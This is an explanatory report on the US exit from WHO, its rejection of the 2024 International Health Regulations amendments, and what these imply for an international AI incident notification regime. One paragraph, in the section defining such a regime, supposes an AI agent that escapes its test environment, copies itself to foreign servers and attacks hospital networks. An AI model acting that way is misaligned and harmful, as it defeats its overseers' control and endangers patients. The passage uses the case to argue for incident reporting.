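# The US withdrawal from WHO and rejection of the 2024 health rules: what they imply for AI emergency notification

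## What did the United States leave, and what did it refuse?

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the health agency of the United Nations. The United States helped found it in 1948 and was its largest funder for decades. In January 2025 the US government gave notice that it would leave. That July it rejected new international rules on health emergencies, and in January 2026 it declared its exit complete. The departure strained the system WHO runs for governments to warn one another of dangerous outbreaks. It also bears on whether states could build a similar system for accidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), and whether that system would survive the loss of a country as important as the United States.

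WHO's highest decision-making body is the World Health Assembly, a yearly meeting of its member states. The Assembly adopted the International Health Regulations (IHR), which require states to report dangerous health events to WHO. It last rewrote them in 2005, and that version took effect in 2007. WHO, in *International Health Regulations*, counts 196 states parties, meaning states legally bound by the rules. These are all 194 WHO members and two non-members.

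Besides stopping disease, the Regulations aim to avoid needless interference with travel and trade. A government deciding whether to report an outbreak knows that it may lose tourists and export orders within days if it does. The Regulations therefore put some limits on how other countries can react. A state that turns away travellers or goods, or holds them for more than 24 hours, must generally explain its health reasons to WHO within 48 hours of doing so.

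### How an alert travels

Suppose doctors in a port city see a cluster of severe pneumonia cases that no laboratory test can explain. The hospital reports the cluster to the health authorities, who have to decide whether it is serious enough to report abroad. WHO's *International Health Regulations* (IHR, 2005) require every state party to have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour.

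They do this with a flow chart, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, which has four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? Two yes answers are enough to require a report, according to the Regulations' *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument*. Four diseases must be reported whatever the answers: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), and human influenza of a new subtype. For others, such as cholera and Ebola, the authorities must always work through the chart. The pneumonia in the port city is on neither list, but it is serious and unexpected, so the state must report it.

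The Focal Point then has 24 hours to notify WHO. This period starts with the assessment, not the first case, which leaves some room for delay before it begins. After the first notification, the state must keep sending what it learns, including laboratory results, the number of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken.

The Regulations provide for governments that prefer to keep quiet. WHO may act on reports from other sources, but it must first ask the government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply and hand over the information it has. If it turns down WHO's offer of help, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is large enough. Another country that finds the same pneumonia in a traveller from the port city should also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

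When a state notifies WHO of a risk, WHO must send other states, in confidence, the information they need to respond. But it may not make the notification itself generally available to other governments until, for example, it has confirmed international spread, control measures look unlikely to work, or the affected state lacks the capacity to contain the disease. WHO must also consult that state before releasing the information. These limits are presumably meant to reduce the harm a state risks by reporting early, though they leave some governments uninformed for a while.

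In the last step, WHO's head, the Director-General, may declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the affected state. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The state can put its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

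A declaration brings temporary recommendations, on matters such as screening travellers or quarantine. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Governments face no penalty for reporting late or not at all. States are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation, and only those that have agreed to arbitration in advance must accept it. The arrangement depends on governments seeing enough benefit in taking part.

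### What an AI notification regime would be

An AI notification regime is a set of international rules or channels for promptly reporting serious AI incidents across borders. In a hypothetical case, a company in one country is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions. The agent gets out of its test environment, copies itself to rented servers in a second country, and starts breaking into hospital networks in a third from there. Under a notification regime, the company would tell a contact point in its own government, which would warn the other two governments within a fixed time and give them enough technical detail to find the copies and shut them down. Without one, the hospitals might learn of the agent only when their systems failed.

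The IHR are an obvious model for planners because they already have working rules for who notifies whom, how quickly, what counts as serious, who else may see the report, and what happens if a government stays silent. But most developers of the most capable AI models are based in the United States and China. If either country left an AI notification regime built on the IHR model, the regime would lose its official channel to many of the places where an incident is likely to begin.

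### Membership, the Regulations and the pandemic agreement

The United States dealt differently with its WHO membership, the rules on reporting outbreaks, and a new treaty on pandemics, so leaving WHO did not end all of its obligations at once.

The United States says it has left the World Health Organization (WHO). Membership rests on the WHO Constitution, a 1946 treaty, and members pay dues, vote in the Assembly and sit on the organisation's governing bodies. In a fact sheet on the withdrawal, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported that the government had ended all funding, recalled its staff and contractors from WHO offices, and stopped taking part officially in WHO's committees and technical working groups. HHS put recent annual US payments at about $111 million in mandatory dues and roughly $570 million in voluntary contributions.

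The duty to report outbreaks comes from the IHR and does not depend on WHO membership, as the two non-member parties show. The United States rejected only the amendments to the Regulations that the Assembly adopted in June 2024, and its notice did not end its participation in the 2005 Regulations. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the amendments line by line. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt economies. Each state must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and WHO must help states get "timely and equitable access" to vaccines, medicines and other products during an emergency. The amendments did not change the duty to notify WHO within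 24 hours. The amended version has been in force since 19 September 2025 and, by WHO's count, applies to 182 of the 196 parties.

The pandemic agreement is a separate treaty, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. No country, including the United States, has joined it, because it cannot open for signature until negotiators finish an annex. The annex would set up a system for rapidly sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and for fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments were still aiming in November 2026 to have the annex ready for the Assembly of May 2027. The United States had stopped negotiating long before then, on the president's orders.

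### The US steps in order

The 2025 withdrawal was the United States' second attempt to leave the WHO. The first began during the COVID-19 pandemic, in Donald Trump's first term, and ended when Joe Biden took office.

- 6 July 2020: The United States notified the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official record of the WHO Constitution, that it would leave in a year's time. The UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric (2020), in *Note to Correspondents in answer to questions regarding the World Health Organization*, explained that the country had joined in 1948 on its own conditions for leaving, which included a year's notice and full payment of its dues.
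- 20 January 2021: The new administration retracted the notice, more than five months before it would have taken effect. The United Nations, in *United States of America* (2021), reproduced the letter, which promised that the country would remain "a full participant and a global leader" in confronting threats to health.
- 20 January 2025: On the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14155, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025). It announced the withdrawal, paused funding, recalled US staff, and told the Secretary of State to cease negotiations on both the pandemic agreement and the IHR amendments. It also revoked the retraction of 2021.
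- 22 January 2025: The formal notice took effect as a notice. The United Nations, in *United States of America* (2025), did not treat the old notice from 2020 as having come back to life, and gave 22 January 2026 as the date on which the withdrawal would take effect.
- 18 July 2025: The State Department sent WHO the US rejection of the 2024 amendments. The deadline was the next day, according to HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025).
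- 22 January 2026: HHS and the State Department declared the withdrawal complete.

The United States rejected the new rules in July 2025, midway through the year's notice for leaving WHO. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said in a joint statement from HHS that leaving WHO would not have stopped the rules from binding the country, so the government had a reason not to wait until it was out. The administration therefore treated membership and the Regulations as separate matters.

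### The official reasons

Trump's order gives four reasons for leaving WHO. It says WHO mishandled COVID-19 and other health crises, failed to adopt urgent reforms, and could not show that it was independent of "inappropriate political influence" from its member states. It also says WHO charged the United States too much, while China, with a far larger population, contributed nearly 90 percent less.

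A year later the government gave details of the first and third of these. In HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the two departments argued that WHO had been slow to declare an emergency in early 2020 and that the world lost "critical weeks" as a result. During that time, they said, WHO's leaders praised China's response despite evidence that China had underreported cases, suppressed information and delayed confirming that the virus passed between people. They also faulted WHO for playing down asymptomatic transmission and being slow to acknowledge airborne spread. They objected that WHO's report on the pandemic's origin had rejected the possibility that scientists created the virus, although China had withheld early genetic sequences and information about the laboratories in Wuhan. In a statement HHS released the same day, Rubio and Kennedy accused WHO more bluntly of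 having "obstructed the timely and accurate sharing of critical information".

Much of the US complaint was that China had failed to report honestly and that WHO had tolerated this. That is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI notification regime under which the United States and China would have to trust each other's reports.

The reasons for rejecting the amendments were different and had more to do with sovereignty. Kennedy and Rubio objected that the new rules gave WHO more authority in emergencies and unduly influenced US health policy. They found the wording vague and feared it would steer responses towards "political issues like solidarity" rather than speed. They said the amendments would compel countries to adopt digital health documents and might stifle scientific debate, and that the public had too little say in drafting them. They also thought the changes did too little about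 political pressure on WHO, especially from China. The HHS press release went further, asserting that WHO would gain the power to order global lockdowns, although the Regulations describe its recommendations as advice.

WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the US reasons for leaving "untrue" (News On AIR, *WHO chief says reasons United States gave for withdrawing 'untrue'*, 2026). In a statement of 24 January 2026, two days after the declared exit, WHO (2026) said that the decision made both the United States and the world less safe. WHO still referred only to a "notification of withdrawal", which its governing bodies had yet to consider. Rubio and Kennedy complained that WHO was refusing to hand over the American flag from outside its headquarters, on the ground that it had not approved the withdrawal, and was claiming that the United States owed it money.

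## Has the United States legally left WHO?

Whether the United States has legally left WHO is disputed, and WHO's members have so far avoided answering the question directly. The US government holds that its membership ended on 22 January 2026. AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reported that, according to the US mission in Geneva, the American flag was on its way home before the end of that month. But the US had not paid its bill, and Tedros, WHO's Director-General, holds that leaving depends on paying. Several international lawyers agree. The answer affects whether the US keeps accruing dues, how a later administration could return, and how easily other countries could follow the US in leaving, but not the duty to report outbreaks.

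### A constitution with no way out

The drafters of the WHO Constitution deliberately left out a withdrawal clause. In a January 2026 report to member states, Tedros recalled that the drafters had wanted WHO to be "completely universal" because the struggle against disease was worldwide (Fletcher, 2026, *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*). They foresaw a member leaving only if WHO amended its constitution in a way that the member could not accept.

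Under the general rule in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that is silent on withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (2026) applies this test to WHO and finds no general right, because the drafters had discussed withdrawal only in connection with unacceptable amendments. Think Global Health (2026), a magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that some scholars find support for a right to leave in the 1945 conference that finalised the UN Charter, which has no exit clause either. Delegates there accepted that a UN body cannot make a state stay once that state believes the body's purpose has failed.

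WHO faced the question of whether members could leave as early as 1949, when the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia announced their withdrawal. Ukraine and Byelorussia were Soviet republics with their own seats. By Think Global Health's count, six allied governments followed in 1950, bringing the total to nine, though other accounts put it at seven. They stopped paying their contributions, which left a large gap in WHO's budget. Brock Chisholm, then Director-General, replied that the constitution did not provide for withdrawal and that these countries were only "inactive" members whose seats remained open to them.

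WHO lost nothing by using the label, which later proved useful. Relations eased after Stalin's death in 1953, and by 1956 the absent governments had returned without having to join again. WHO charged them 5 percent of the dues for the years they had missed, which implied that they had been members all along. The United Nations similarly accepted a reduced payment when Indonesia returned after walking out in 1965.

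### The right the United States reserved in 1948

Before the United States joined, Congress noticed that WHO's constitution had no exit clause. It authorised membership through a joint resolution, which passes both houses like an ordinary law. In it, the United States kept the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that its financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". This provision is still federal law, in the U.S. Code's *Withdrawal from Organization on one-year notice* (1948).

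President Harry Truman then accepted the WHO Constitution "subject to the provisions of that joint resolution", according to the Just Security article *The Legal Problem with Trump's WHO Order*. That made the reservation part of the US offer to join. On 2 July 1948 the World Health Assembly unanimously recognised the US ratification as valid. Some delegations had argued that every other country needed the same right to leave, but none obtained it in writing. The United States therefore has a right to leave that no other member has, but it must leave on the terms it set.

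The United States gave the year's notice but did not pay. Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) reports that the State Department told NPR the country would make no payments before withdrawing, because WHO's pandemic failures had already cost American taxpayers and the economy too much.

### Is payment a condition of leaving?

The United States holds that its exit was complete once the one-year notice period ended. The government stated on 22 January that the 1948 arrangement does not require it to pay before leaving. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told NPR that a sovereign country is entitled to leave. The State Department's explanation concerned WHO's conduct, not the 1948 wording, but one can make a case for the US position from that wording. It might contain a right to leave and a separate promise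 to pay. A government that broke the promise would then owe a debt but would still be out, much as a tenant who moves out after giving proper notice may still owe rent.

The United Nations gave this reading some support by naming 22 January 2026 as the date of the exit. But it tied that date to the joint resolution, including its proviso, and still listed the United States as a party on that day.

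On the opposite reading, payment is a condition precedent, so the right to leave cannot take effect until the US pays. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) argues for this reading from the proviso's plain language, its purpose, and the fact that Congress included it. The article also cites a July 1947 Senate hearing at which the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee explained that withdrawing included an obligation to pay the year's dues, "so that we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements". WHO's secretariat took the same view in *Assessed contributions* (2025), a budget paper from the month after the US notice, which described payment as "a condition of withdrawal".

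The Senate record is less decisive than Just Security suggests, because a duty that withdrawal "includes" could fall due before or after the withdrawal takes effect. The rest of the evidence favours WHO. Lawyers ordinarily use "provided, however" to limit the right they have just described, and the proviso would have done little to protect WHO's budget if the United States could ignore it and still leave on schedule.

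### Which year is "current"?

In his January 2026 report, Tedros took no final position on the US case. He asked the member states to decide whether payment was a condition of the right to withdraw, and which year Congress had meant by the "current fiscal year". It could be 2025, when the notice arrived, 2026, when the withdrawal was due to take effect, or some other year.

Just Security suggests that the vagueness may be an accident of drafting. The Senate's first version had a 90-day notice period, so the notice and the exit would usually have fallen in the same year. After the period was lengthened to twelve months, they almost never would. The article also says it is unclear whether "in full" covers only the dues for the year in question or older debts as well. The amount owed depends on both uncertainties. The sums below use WHO's figure of $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025 and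 its draft figure of $155.6 million for 2026, and leave out a small amount that Just Security reports from 2023.

| Meaning of "current fiscal year" | That year's dues only | Including unpaid dues since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, the year of the notice | $130.3 million | $260.6 million |
| 2026, the year of the planned exit | $155.6 million | $416.2 million |

Just Security argues that the United States must pay at least everything due through 2025. The Senate chair's 1947 reference to dues for "whatever current year in which we withdraw" suggests a later date. The choice of year makes no practical difference for now, because the United States had paid none of these bills when it declared its exit complete, so it had not paid enough under any reading. The year would matter if a US government offered to pay.

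### Why the published debts differ

News reports and legal commentaries have put the US debt to WHO at $133 million, about $260 million or about $280 million, though all three figures cover roughly the same unpaid bills.

Fletcher reaches the middle figure by adding dues of $130.3 million for 2024, which the Biden administration had not paid when it left office, to the same amount for 2025. The late payment was not unusual in itself, as the United States often pays UN agencies many months late.

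The $133 million figure comes from Just Security, which counts $65 million for each of those two years and a little over $3 million from 2023. But $65 million is half of the annual bill. Since 2014, WHO has invoiced any member that owes $200,000 or more a year half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, according to *Assessed Contributions*, a guide for its finance staff. WHO's *Statement of Account* (2020) for the United States lists two nearly equal sums for each year, apparently one in each currency. The $133 million figure therefore seems to leave out the francs. Just Security's figure for the 2026 dues, just over $77 million, is likewise half of WHO's draft figure.

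CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reported the highest figure, $278 million for 2024 and 2025, which came from WHO officials. The exchange rate is the most likely reason this differs from $260.6 million. Half of the unpaid amount is owed in francs, so it is worth more in dollars when the franc rises. A rise of about 13 percent since WHO set the bills would account for the whole difference.

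### What the member states did in 2026

Steven Solomon, WHO's principal legal officer, said in January 2026 that only the member states could settle whether the United States had met its conditions for withdrawal (Jerving, 2026, *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?*). The matter went first to the Executive Board, a 34-member body that sets the World Health Assembly's agenda, for its meeting of 2 to 7 February.

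The Board took no position on the US withdrawal. Israel was the only Board member to speak about it, AFP reported. Its ambassador, Daniel Meron, said that the withdrawal had taken effect and that no WHO forum had any reason to discuss it further. China, which was not on the Board, said it was astonished by the others' silence and objected that members "cannot enter or exit at their will". Speaking to reporters in April, Tedros still maintained that the withdrawal depended on two conditions and that the arrears were unpaid, according to Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief* (2026).

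The Assembly came closest to an answer on 21 May 2026, when its Committee B agreed to suspend US voting rights from May 2027 if the dues for 2024 and 2025 were still unpaid (Health Policy Watch, *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*, 2026). Article 7 of WHO's constitution allows it to suspend the vote of a member that does not pay, and in practice it considers doing so once the arrears reach the amount due for the previous two full years. The United States was listed with nine developing countries, including Nigeria and Panama. The committee adopted the measure by consensus without debate, and the full Assembly normally approves such decisions the same way.

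Gian Luca Burci, a former legal counsel of WHO, called the decision politically and legally "consequential". In his view, it showed that WHO had not accepted the withdrawal and still regarded the United States as a member. His reasoning is sound, because a country that has left has no vote to suspend. But the governments made the decision as part of a routine list of debtors, and none of them argued the legal point aloud. They treated the United States as a member without ruling that it was one, so they could take a different view later.

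### Argentina tests the general rule

Argentina gave notice on 17 March 2025 and declared exactly a year later that it had left. It had joined in 1948 without reserving any right to leave, so it relied on the Vienna Convention. In his January report, Tedros advised members not to accept the notice as effective unless the Assembly wanted to depart from its past practice. The Board nevertheless adopted a draft by Argentina and Israel, without objection, asking the Assembly to recognise the exit. Australia and Switzerland wanted more legal clarity before committing.

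At the Assembly, Paraguay proposed formal recognition, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave the matter open. They compromised on 22 May. The Assembly "took note" of Argentina's communication, promised always to welcome the country's cooperation, and decided that no further action "at this stage is desirable", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

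Observers drew opposite conclusions from this text. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*, read it as a refusal that left the country's status unresolved. *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, reported that the Assembly had "formally acknowledged" the withdrawal. Sassmannshausen's reading fits the adopted wording better, because to take note of a letter is to record that it arrived, even if the letter gives an exit date. The phrase "formally acknowledge" comes from an earlier draft resolution, which the compromise replaced. Think Global Health (2026) quoted that draft in an article published before the Assembly met.

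The Assembly did not reject Argentina's notice either, and Argentina can go on acting as a former member. Burci expected the United Nations to keep both Argentina and the United States on its list of WHO members because there was no express decision. The governments thus ended up close to Chisholm's approach of 1949, except that he openly said the absent countries were still members.

The ambiguity is useful in practice because recognising Argentina's exit would have given every other member a way to leave that the constitution does not mention. According to Israel's representative on the Board, strong voices in Israel were also calling for the country to leave at the time.

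### Could the president leave without Congress?

It is also unclear how the United States can leave WHO under its own law. It joined through a 1948 joint resolution of Congress rather than a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate. The Constitution sets out no procedure for leaving such an agreement, and the resolution does not specify who may give notice.

Past practice supports the president's authority to withdraw. Ronald Reagan took the United States out of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. George W. Bush took it back in without a new act of Congress, and Trump took it out again. No court has ruled on whether presidents may do this alone, as Just Security noted in its article on Trump's order.

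The case against Trump is stronger on the unpaid dues than on the notice. Congress made paying the dues a condition of leaving WHO, and he left without paying them. Just Security describes withdrawal on any other terms as "incompatible with" the will of Congress. The phrase comes from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 Supreme Court case, which argued that a president's power is weakest when he acts against what Congress wants. On this view Trump could withhold the dues or withdraw, but not both. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University who directs a centre that works with WHO, goes further, arguing that Trump broke a federal law and that, since Congress took the country into WHO, Congress should decide whether it leaves.

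Jerving reported that Gostin tried to bring a lawsuit on those grounds. Lawyers and advocates warned him that he might lack standing, which requires a person who sues to have suffered a concrete injury from the act in question. It is hard to show that an unpaid bill to an international organisation has injured any particular American. Congress could have objected, but Gostin saw almost no chance of that while Republican votes were needed. The exit has therefore gone ahead without a court ruling or a vote in Congress on whether it was lawful.

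Because a president ordered the withdrawal alone, a later one may be able to reverse it. Gostin has little doubt that a later president could rejoin by executive order. Terrell (2026), in *Congress Wants to Make America's WHO Exit Permanent*, an article in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, fears this and urges Congress to rule it out by law. Think Global Health, however, argues that if WHO accepted the exit, rejoining might require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which would be very hard to get. That seems too strict, since the United States first joined by joint resolution. If WHO never accepts the exit, a future president could avoid this question by resuming a membership that had not lapsed.

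### What the exit clause achieved

The one-year notice period gave Biden time to cancel Trump's first attempt to leave WHO. The Senate had also wanted to spare WHO an abrupt loss of income, but the notice period did little to protect it the second time, because US payments stopped when the period began. WHO went on to cut nearly a quarter of its workforce.

The payment condition did not get the United States to pay its debt. Congress set no penalty for breaking it and named nobody to judge compliance. WHO's main sanction against debtors is the loss of their vote, which means little to a government that has stopped attending. WHO also cannot force payment.

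The condition gave WHO a legal ground for refusing to treat the exit as final, and so for keeping the debt on its books and a seat open. This would have been much harder to argue if Congress had reserved a right to leave on notice alone. If WHO offered the United States the terms it gave the Soviet bloc, the country would owe 5 percent of its dues for 2024 and 2025, or about $13 million. Gostin expects WHO would not insist even on that, because it needs the United States back more than it needs the arrears.

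## How did the United States refuse the 2024 amendments, and which rules still bind it?

The US rejection of the 2024 amendments raises far fewer legal doubts than its exit from WHO. The IHR contain a procedure for refusing amendments, and the United States followed it two days before the deadline. The 2005 version of the IHR still binds the United States.

### Bound unless it objects

Most treaties bind only the states that join them, so a state that does nothing is not bound. To join, a government signs the text, its parliament usually approves it, and the state then ratifies it by formally declaring its consent. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, explains that the pandemic agreement works this way because the World Health Assembly adopted it under Article 19 of WHO's constitution.

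Article 22 of WHO's constitution makes regulations such as the IHR binding on every member that does not refuse them in time. Article 21 lets the Assembly adopt these regulations on a short list of subjects, including measures against the international spread of disease. Phelan and Gostin (2025) explain in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* that the drafters of WHO's first such regulations, in 1951, wanted rules that could keep up with medicine and transport without the "cumbrous procedure" of special conferences and ratifications. Under this method, none of WHO's 194 members opted out of the 2005 Regulations.

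A government can reject an amendment under Article 61 of the Regulations, and the amendment then does not take effect for that state. Or it can accept the amendment with a reservation under Article 62 that excludes or limits part of it. WHO's member states acknowledged both rights in the resolution that adopted the 2024 amendments.

Rejecting amendments is much simpler than entering a reservation, because a state needs neither reasons nor anyone else's agreement. A reservation must be compatible with the purpose of the Regulations, and other parties have three months to object to it. If a third of them object and the state does not withdraw the reservation, the Assembly can refuse it by majority vote. A government that dislikes a few clauses therefore has some incentive to reject all the amendments. In July 2025 the United States complained about particular parts of the text, such as the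 provisions on digital health documents, but rejected all of it.

### Ten months to refuse

The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024. The time limits ran from 19 September 2024, when the Director-General formally notified states of the adoption. A refusal that arrives after the deadline has no effect.

| | Most states, including the United States | Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia |
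|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | 19 September 2024 | 19 September 2024 |
| Last day to refuse | 19 July 2025 (10 months) | 19 March 2026 (18 months) |
| Entry into force | 19 September 2025 (12 months) | 19 September 2026 (24 months) |

Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had longer because they had rejected an amendment, adopted in May 2022, that shortened both periods for everyone else. That amendment took effect on 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted the larger package. KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S* (2024), a guide from an American health policy research group, still gave the old periods more than two weeks later.

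According to Phelan and Gostin, the United States itself proposed the shorter deadlines to WHO in January 2022. Under the old deadlines, it could have waited to reject the amendments until March 2026, two months after it declared its exit from WHO complete.

Trump's order of January 2025 did not by itself exempt the United States from the amendments. The order came after negotiations on them had ended, and it declared that they would have no binding force on the country. But as Phelan and Gostin point out, it did not expressly instruct anyone to notify WHO's Director-General that the United States rejected them. Without that rejection, the amendments would have taken effect for the United States on 19 September 2025.

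The United States formally rejected the 2024 amendments as a whole in a short diplomatic note from its mission in Geneva. WHO recorded the note's arrival on 17 July 2025, a day before the government announced the rejection. The note cites the relevant articles but gives no reasons.

### What the amendments changed

The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General declares by the same procedure as an ordinary international emergency. Negotiators were responding to the early months of COVID-19. The Director-General declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but some governments delayed a full response, partly because he had not used the word "pandemic". He first used it on 11 March, when it had no legal meaning under the Regulations. Declaring a pandemic emergency does not by itself give states any further duties under the Regulations.

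The new National IHR Authority has a different job from the Focal Point, which handles urgent messages with WHO, but a government may give both jobs to the same office.

Developing countries wanted a new fund to help them meet their obligations. They got a Coordinating Financial Mechanism instead, which studies what countries need, lists the money available from existing sources and helps governments apply for it. States also agreed to maintain or increase their own health-emergency spending as necessary, but only as far as their laws and resources allow.

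A new committee of all the states parties is to meet at least once every two years to help governments carry out the Regulations. Under its founding article, it is "facilitative and consultative in nature only". It can share good practice and technical advice, but it cannot punish a state that fails to report an outbreak.

Article 3 now requires states to promote equity and solidarity when they apply the Regulations. Article 13 turns these principles into specific duties. During an international emergency, WHO must work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other products. On request, it must help countries expand production and, within 30 days, pass on the technical files that manufacturers have submitted to it for approval. Subject to their laws and resources, states must support this work and make available the relevant terms of their research agreements for such products.

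The changes to outbreak reporting were modest. The amendments expressly require authorities to use the four-question chart for any cluster of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, such as the pneumonia in the imagined port city. Phelan and Gostin think such a cluster would probably have gone through the chart anyway. If a government has too little information to complete the chart, the amended text says it "should" keep WHO informed, where the old text said "may". The amendments make the same change to the rule on WHO sharing information with other states when a government turns down its help.

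KFF expected the amendments to add little to US obligations. The United States would have had to name a national authority, probably within HHS, and send WHO updates on its progress. In an emergency, it would also have had to provide information about American health products and research, and work with companies and others on fair access.

### From sponsor to opponent

The United States largely initiated the talks that produced the amendments. In January 2022 the Biden administration sent WHO a detailed redraft of the Regulations. *United States Fast Tracks Proposal to Change WHO Rules* (Fletcher, 2022) describes it from a leaked copy. The redraft would have given a government 48 hours to accept WHO's help with a suspected outbreak. If the government did not accept, and the danger was large enough, WHO would have had to share its information with other states immediately. The redraft would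 also have asked governments to share the genetic sequences of suspect pathogens, created regional and intermediate alerts below the level of a global emergency, and set up a committee to monitor compliance.

Loyce Pace, then the HHS assistant secretary for global affairs, said that close to 50 countries had signed on to the approach. A former WHO official told Fletcher that the United States had broken a roughly ten-year-old "surreal dogma" that nobody should ever amend the IHR.

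Other governments then added proposals, bringing the total to more than 300. According to KFF, HHS led the US delegation and the United States held one of the negotiating group's vice-chairs. When the Assembly adopted the amendments, Phelan and Gostin counted the United States among the 35 countries that spoke in support. Only Slovakia spoke against them, while Argentina, Iran, the Netherlands, Russia and the United Kingdom reserved their positions.

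KFF was generous in judging that the final text reflected the main US priorities. The negotiators added a level of alarm above the existing one, but none below it. They dropped the 48-hour limit for accepting WHO's help, and the amended Regulations do not require countries to share pathogen samples or sequences. The compliance committee became an advisory forum. Phelan and Gostin, who both took part in the process as advisers, attribute the weak wording to governments' defence of their sovereignty.

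The outcome gave some support to the later US complaint that the amendments did too little about political pressure on WHO during outbreaks. It fits less well with the complaint that they gave WHO too much authority, because the US redraft would have given WHO more power to act without a government's consent. The United States endorsed the amendments in June 2024 and, under a new administration, rejected the same text in July 2025. Republican lawmakers had been criticising the negotiations since before the vote.

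### Which other states refused

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: the United States, Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Most of the notes that the other ten sent to WHO do not support the South Centre's suggestion that they acted mainly to assert their sovereignty over health security.

Seven of the eleven (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) said they could not complete the necessary domestic procedures in time, and most said they would withdraw their rejection once they had. Germany wrote that it "greatly regrets" having to reject the amendments. Canada had accepted the shorter deadlines on 24 May 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), but fourteen months later it told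 WHO that it needed more time than they allowed.

The remaining notes contain little explanation. Argentina referred to a review of the legal, institutional and budgetary implications, and Israel referred to "the continuation of the current circumstances". Italy, like the United States, gave WHO no reason.

Some governments with doubts still decided in time. The United Kingdom reserved its position in June 2024, used the ten months for a review across government, and then let all the amendments take effect, as ministers told Parliament. The Holy See accepted the amendments with two reservations and four declarations.

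The shorter deadline thus brought the new rules into force a year sooner, but it also led several of their supporters to reject them. An opt-out rule for AI incidents would involve the same trade-off. The shorter deadline also left three versions of the Regulations in force when the amendments took effect in September 2025.

| Version in force on 19 September 2025 | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
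| With the 2022 deadlines and the 2024 amendments | All other parties | 182 |
| With the 2022 deadlines only | United States, Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, Philippines | 10 |
| With neither | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia | 4 |

### Why the duty to report survives

The United States still has a duty to notify WHO of outbreaks within 24 hours. That duty comes from the 2005 text of the International Health Regulations (IHR), which has bound the country since 2007. The deadline for rejecting that text passed in December 2006. Some press reports have said that the United States rejected the duty, but they confuse the 2024 amendments with the Regulations themselves. The HHS press release made the two easy to confuse, because it described what "the amended IHR" would do and then warned that "these regulations" would become binding unless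 the country rejected them by 19 July.

WHO also says the United States remains a state party to the IHR. Abdi Rahman Mahamud, WHO's director of emergency alert and response, stressed this on 7 May 2026, during a deadly hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, according to The Peninsula's *WHO says good cooperation with US on hantavirus, despite withdrawal* (2026).

All the reporting duties of the 2005 text therefore still apply to the United States, including the duty to run a Focal Point. According to KFF, three parts of HHS shared that job in 2024. An operations centre watched for messages around the clock, the Office of Global Affairs assessed events, and the preparedness office authorised formal notifications to WHO. The country is also expected to send WHO a yearly assessment of its ability to detect and handle emergencies.

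### Can a country leave WHO and stay in the Regulations?

The Regulations do not directly address what happens when a member leaves WHO. The United States became a party because it was a member when the 2005 version took effect and had not opted out, so one could argue that its duties should end with its membership. Phelan and Gostin find a closer analogy in Article 64, which allows states outside WHO to be parties. The Holy See and Liechtenstein are the established examples, and Palestine joined in December 2025, which would bring the total number of parties to 197.

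The US government's own conduct supports this reading, since it thought it had to reject the amendments even though it was already leaving WHO.

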